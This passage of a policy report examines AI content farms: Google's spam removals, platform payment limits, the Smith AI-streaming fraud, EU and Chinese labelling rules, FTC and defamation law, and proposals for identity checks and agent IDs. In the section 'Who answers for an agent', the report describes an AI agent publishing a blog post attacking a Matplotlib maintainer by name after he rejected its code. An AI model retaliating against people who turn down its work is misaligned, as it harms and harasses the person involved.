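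A fairer test would compare how quickly Google removes similar farms with and without its adverts, but no such comparison has been found. Originality.ai's count can't answer the question because it left out AdSense sites, on the grounds that too many were low-quality.

### Honest sites that lose their readers

Small publishers complain that Google's updates also hurt honest sites. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a legal article, cites a site owner who reported losing 90% of search traffic in one day around the March 2024 update. Google had launched the spam rules and a broad change to its rankings on the same day, so an owner who received no notice couldn't tell whether Google had classed the site as spam or had just ranked its competitors higher.

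One forum post doesn't show how often this happens. Of the 175 removed sites that Originality.ai examined, 24 showed no clear sign of AI text. Some may have been honest sites, but others may have been farms with human writers, which the rule also covers. Google told publishers in March 2024 that they didn't need to do anything new if they had been making satisfying content for people. That guidance is little help to owners who believe they were already doing so.

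### Platforms that don't pay for AI content

Social media platforms can leave a post online and refuse to pay for it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content, but only six limited payment for it. Patreon was one of the six, and the other five had these rules:

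| Platform | Limit on earning money from AI content |
|---|---|
| Medium | No AI-generated writing behind the paywall |
| Pixiv | No payment |
| Reddit | No payment |
| DeviantArt | Sellers must label it |
| SoundCloud | Only music made with its partners' AI tools qualifies |

These limits depend on how each platform defines "AI-generated." Pixiv, an art community, uses the term for works in which AI did all or most of the production, so an artist who used AI for one small detail should still qualify. Medium's definition excludes grammar checkers and help with an outline.

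Most of these platforms serve writers, artists or musicians, and none is a main payer for AI video. YouTube's rule on inauthentic content limits payment for mass-produced videos but does not ban AI. YouTube has reworded its guidance twice since Gao and colleagues collected their data, and the six platforms may have changed their rules too.

Gao and colleagues found no platform that offered an appeal to people who lost income under these rules. Medium stated that removal from its payment scheme "is final and there are no appeals". The study covered only passages that mention AI, so a general complaints procedure might help in some cases. One of its nine authors works for Google, which owns YouTube. By contrast, website owners who receive a manual spam penalty from Google can ask for another review.

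### Taking away readers or taking away money

Removing a site from search is the quicker way to stop a farm. Google completed its August 2026 spam update in under three days (*August 2026 spam update*, 2026). Once removed, a farm that depends on search loses new income of every kind, including commissions and sponsorship.

But the operator keeps what the farm has already earned. If the advertising network had refused to pay the three-week site, its operator would have lost $127 instead of gaining $778, even if Google had taken just as long to notice the site. Withholding payment therefore works even when detection is slow, as long as the network does it before the first payout.

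Visibility penalties are also easier to dodge than the loss of a payment account. A new web address and hosting cost $22 in the same example. Google forbids operators to continue their abuse on new sites, but it first has to recognize that the sites share an owner. A new payment account needs a name, a bank account and tax details, and on TikTok it also needs more than 10,000 followers. An operator can still borrow a relative's name. The advertising manager Mediavine came out against AI content soon after the March 2024 removals, but an operator can look for a less careful advertising network.

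Refusing payment has no effect on operators who earn their money outside the platform. Some of the TikTok accounts that AI Forensics followed sold courses or health supplements, and Clickout appears to earn most of its money from gambling commissions. Such operators need an audience, so losing visibility would hurt them much more.

Wrongly removing an honest site from search does more harm than wrongly refusing to pay it. A plumber who uses AI to write a page about blocked drains may lose customers if the page disappears from search results, but would not lose them if an advertising network rejected it. A writer on Medium who loses payment can still reach readers.

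A ban on paying for AI content deliberately excludes some honest work. Somebody who reports a story carefully and has a language model write it up in a second language would earn nothing from it on Medium, though Google's rule would allow it. It would be fairer to hold a new account's first payment until a person has reviewed the account. This would delay the writer's payment by a few weeks while still preventing the operator of the three-week site from being paid.

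## What the law can do about the people behind the farms

A platform can cut off an operator's readers or income, but a court can also order the operator to hand back money and send them to prison. The clearest case is *United States v. Michael Smith*. Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used software to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected millions of dollars in royalties from streaming services, not from advertising. A federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

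### Songs that only software played

The indictment, published as the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how the scheme worked:

1. Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts in invented names, with up to 10,000 active at a time.
2. He paid for the accounts with debit cards, after telling the card company that the invented people were his employees.
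3. Software on rented computers played his songs continuously and hid the fact that all the accounts belonged to one person.
4. Streaming services and royalty collectors paid him for the plays.

In October 2017 Smith worked out that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, those 661,440 plays would bring in $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

That money came out of other musicians' income. A streaming service puts a share of its revenue into a pool and divides it by plays:

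payment = pool × own plays ÷ all plays

If a royalty pool holds $1 million and real listeners play 200 million songs, each play earns half a cent. If bots then add 10 million plays, their owner collects $47,619 and everyone else gets that much less between them. Smith's scheme must therefore have taken money from musicians, although each probably lost very little. His lawyers argued instead that it hadn't really affected any artists, as Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*.

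The AI songs helped Smith avoid detection. Streaming services grew suspicious when one song had too many plays, and Smith's own catalogue was small. If 661,440 daily plays were spread over ten songs, each song would get about 66,000, but with 100,000 songs each would get fewer than seven. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied Smith with thousands of extra songs a week.

Smith had already been faking plays for about a year by then, so the fraud didn't depend on AI. The charges concerned lies to inflate the play counts and collect royalties. After the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which distributes songwriters' royalties, stopped paying Smith in 2023, his representatives also falsely claimed that a human had written the songs. The indictment lists this among the false statements, but most of the case would have had no basis if real people had been playing the songs.

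In 2024 prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count carrying up to five years, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. Prosecutors had asked for a sentence of nearly four years.

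### A farm with real readers

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money through false statements that matter to whoever pays. Publishing a badly written AI article is not wire fraud, because when a person opens it, the advertiser gets what it paid for, a chance to show that person an advert.

People who run a content farm could be prosecuted if they fake its readers. In 2021 an American court sentenced Aleksandr Zhukov to ten years in prison for Methbot, a scheme that used rented servers to simulate people looking at adverts. Pushpaganda comes close to this by loading adverts in hidden browser tabs.

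An operator who gets into an advertising programme by falsely claiming that journalists write every article could in principle face fraud charges. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that obtaining a contract through an important lie can be fraud even if the defendant didn't intend the other side to lose money. No such prosecution of a content farm has come to light, and simply breaking a platform's terms is usually a matter for contract law.

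### What Europe requires operators to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the law that most directly covers what farms publish. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally has had to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Companies that make AI systems must also put machine-readable marks in the systems' output.

Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but left Article 50 almost unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Only makers of generative systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add the marks.

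The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that a private individual counts as a professional user if the activity regularly brings in money, so Article 50 covers one-person farms. It also covers operators outside the EU if they direct their articles at European readers. Platforms that only distribute other people's material have no labelling duty under Article 50, so it doesn't require Google to label what appears in Discover.

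"Public interest" covers much of what farms write. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention politics, public health, consumer safety and economic news, and give the example of a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease. AutoBait's slideshows about signs of cancer would probably qualify, but a trivia quiz about film stars probably wouldn't.

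The legal definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. A picture can qualify if it shows a person who could plausibly exist and viewers would wrongly take it for real. The pictures of starving men on Facebook would therefore need a label when somebody posts them for money, while a picture of a cat with human fingers would not.

The main exception is for text that a person has properly reviewed and for which a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines set a demanding standard:

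- The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts.
- A grammar check or a quick approval doesn't count, and neither does a review by another AI system.
- If AI makes a substantial change after the review, the exception no longer applies.
- Readers must be able to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

An editor at Brown Brothers Media with 20 minutes per article could hardly have met this standard. But the guidelines are not binding, and an inspector would need evidence of what the editor did in those 20 minutes. If the operator denies using AI, the inspector also has to prove that AI wrote the text, and classifiers make too many mistakes to be sufficient proof on their own.

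The fines are also low for small farms. The maximum is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two. A farm with a turnover of €100,000 therefore risks at most €3,000 per fine. Repeated fines could add up, though an operator might treat the first as an ordinary business expense.

interface's *Position Statement*, from a European policy think tank, argues that disclosure is a useful first step but doesn't protect people enough by itself. The evidence from TikTok supports this view, since labels made no measurable difference to the reach of the AI videos that AI Forensics followed. A reader can also see a label on an article about a nonexistent banknote ban and still believe it.

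### China makes platforms check

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require much more of platforms. AI services must add labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell readers that material is AI-generated, may be AI-generated or is suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. The measures also ban removing or falsifying labels.

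| | EU, Article 50 | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells readers | The person or company using AI to publish | The AI service, the person posting and the platform |
| Text covered | Text informing the public on matters of public interest | AI-generated text in general |
| Exception for human review | Yes, with editorial responsibility | No equivalent exception |
| Platform must look for unlabelled AI material | No | Yes |

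Under the Chinese approach, a platform may label a post even if the operator didn't. Users can ask an AI service for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for adding one, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. But copying text into a new file removes its metadata. The platform then has to rely on the poster's honesty or on detection software, which may mark a human writer's work as suspected AI.

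### Promises of automatic income

The United States has no general federal law requiring labels on AI-written articles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but its cases have mostly concerned people who sell something. In 2011 it sued ten operations that used fake news sites with invented reporters to sell acai berry weight-loss products.

The same law applies to people who sell automated businesses to beginners. In September 2024 the FTC sued Ascend Ecom, which promised buyers thousands of dollars a month in passive income from online shops run with AI tools. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million, and the owners later accepted a ban on selling business opportunities. A freelancer who promises "100% insured revenue" from an automated news site makes a similar claim on a smaller scale.

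In the same month, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce unlimited fake reviews. The agency cancelled the resulting order in December 2025, in part because the complaint had not shown that the tool itself broke the law. The FTC seems to have a stronger case against a false promise of income than against software that somebody else might misuse.

A farm that earns money only from adverts is harder to pursue this way, because its readers pay nothing. False credentials, such as those of Space Daily's invented NASA engineer, might still be deceptive, but the FTC would need to show that they were likely to affect what consumers did. There is no known FTC case against a farm on that basis.

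### Copyright and defamation

Copyright protects the way a journalist tells a story but not the facts in it. A farm can therefore report the same news in its own words, though a close paraphrase may infringe. The French sites that translated articles from Politico had a weaker legal position, because copyright gives the owner control over translations.

If the publisher registered the articles in time, an American court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each one, or up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. A hundred copied articles could cost the operator at least $75,000, far more than most farms earn. But small publishers may not be able to afford a lawsuit, and the cheaper Copyright Claims Board can't hear their claims against people who live abroad.

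A publisher can also ask Google, at almost no cost, to remove a copied page. But the procedure is easy to abuse, as the false complaints against Press Gazette's articles on Clickout show.

Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage the reputation of an identifiable person. It doesn't apply to a made-up story about a giant dodo under the Antarctic ice, but farms can also harm real people. In 2023 Microsoft's news portal MSN carried an article about an Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct, with a photograph of Dave Fanning, who was not the man on trial. The article came from BNN Breaking, a site that used AI to rewrite other outlets' news, The New York Times reported in 2024.

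Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft in Ireland. A large distributor is easier to find than a farm and better able to pay, so a victim has good reason to sue both. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over material that other people supply, so an American in Fanning's position might have been able to sue only the farm.

### Operators abroad

Smith was comparatively easy to prosecute because he lived in the United States and kept money there. Many operators don't. To sue an unknown one, an American victim usually has to:

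1. file a claim against "John Doe"
2. ask the court to make a host, domain seller or advertising network reveal the name on the account
3. deliver the papers to that person, possibly in another country
4. persuade a court there to enforce any judgment

Many American courts require plaintiffs to show evidence that their claim has merit before ordering anyone to identify an anonymous writer, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. This prevents companies from using weak lawsuits to unmask their critics, but it also slows down genuine claims. If the whole process costs $20,000 (a guess), it makes no financial sense to pursue a site that earned its operator $778.

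Criminal investigators have more powers but choose larger targets. Bulgarian police arrested Zhukov, and Bulgaria extradited him to the United States. Prosecutors charged eight men over Methbot and a related scheme, but had only three in custody when they announced the charges in 2018.

### Who answers for an agent

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project requires a human to be involved in every contribution. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then published a blog post attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

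At first, Shambaugh could not find out who was behind the agent. He reports that its operator later contacted him anonymously and described it as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The attack was not a way to make money. According to The Decoder, the operator apologized and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He did not explain why he had left the agent running for six days afterwards.

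Whether a person ordered the attack matters in court, though Shambaugh is right that it makes little difference to the harm, since one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people either way. Somebody who orders a false accusation is responsible for it in the ordinary way. If the operator never saw the post, the victim would have to argue that it was careless to let an agent publish unread posts about real people. Even then, the claim would need a false statement of fact, and much of what a post says about somebody's motives may count as opinion.

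The companies that supplied the language models are less obvious defendants. The operator had switched between several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. The EU's labelling duty probably wouldn't have applied to the operator, because he was not earning money from the agent, but it could apply to somebody who used the same software to run a news site with adverts.

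### Checking who gets paid

Stricter identity checks would make operators easier to find. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and payment details and try to verify them. Cooke describes similar "know your customer" checks as part of the music industry's fight against fraud. Lawmakers could extend the marketplace rule to advertising networks, which set most of their own checks.

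Document checks would be a small burden for honest publishers, but the advertising network would need staff to examine the documents instead of just storing them. Smith got dozens of debit cards by inventing employees, so a check that relies on the customer's word achieves little.

The main objection to identity checks is that they could expose people who need to publish anonymously, such as a blogger who criticizes a violent government and lives on advertising income. The advertising network could keep the name private, but a hacker could steal it or the government could demand it. Limiting the full check to accounts above a certain income would spare the writers who earn the least, but an operator with many sites could then split the income across several accounts to stay below the threshold.

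### Holding the money for longer

Delayed payouts already exist. YouTube's terms let it hold money for up to 90 days during an investigation, and the MLC stopped Smith's royalties more than a year before his arrest. AdSense normally pays for each month's views after the 20th of the next month. If the hypothetical three-week site started on 1 June, its money would not arrive until late July, about a month after Google had removed the site. A longer delay would add nothing in that case, and Google would only need to check the account again before paying.

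A longer delay would help with farms that take months to discover, but honest publishers would have to wait too. Under a 90-day delay, a site that earns $1,000 a month would have about $3,000 withheld at any time. The objection is that the platform decides whether to release the money and may keep it or refund advertisers without giving the publisher a hearing. It could also use that power against lawful but unpopular writers.

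An appeal would help, though it wouldn't make the decision easy. When a streaming service accused Smith of faking plays, he wrote to complain that it had withheld his money and refused to show him any proof, but an innocent musician might have written the same letter.

### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems, including agents, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An identifier would accompany an agent's online activity and could link to information about its developer, its user and past incidents. A website could refuse agents without one, and a victim such as Shambaugh would have somewhere to send a complaint.

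Somebody would have to issue the identifiers, stop people from forging them and keep the records. Free software such as OpenClaw can run on a private computer, so an operator can leave the identifier out. The system would work only if many websites turned unidentified agents away, but text pasted into an ordinary publishing system may show no sign that an agent was involved.

A register of agents could also become a register of their users' opinions, because many people will use agents to write or post for them. Whoever keeps the register could store users' names separately and release them only on a court's order. This would protect people better than making their names public, as long as the courts are independent.

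### Liability for whoever deploys the agent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that people and companies should not escape responsibility by using software that has no intentions. They would judge the use of AI by objective standards, such as whether someone took reasonable care. Under that approach, "I never read it" would be a weak defence for an operator who set an agent to publish without supervision.

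Requiring publishers to take care would make each article more expensive. If an editor earns $30 an hour and spends 20 minutes checking an article, the check costs $10, while the article cost 5 cents to generate. At $5 per thousand page views, the publisher would need about 2,010 views to break even instead of ten. Most of the unattended sites and channels would never have earned that back. A local reporter who uses AI to write up council meetings would also have to bear the cost of checking, although somebody who attended the meeting could check the article much faster.

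Stricter rules that make operators pay for any false statement, however careful they were, run into constitutional limits in the United States. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states can't impose liability for defamation without fault, because publishers would avoid true stories they weren't sure they could prove. Public officials and other public figures must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never reads the farm's articles may have no doubts about them, so this requirement could protect the least careful farms unless courts treat choosing not to read the articles as reckless.
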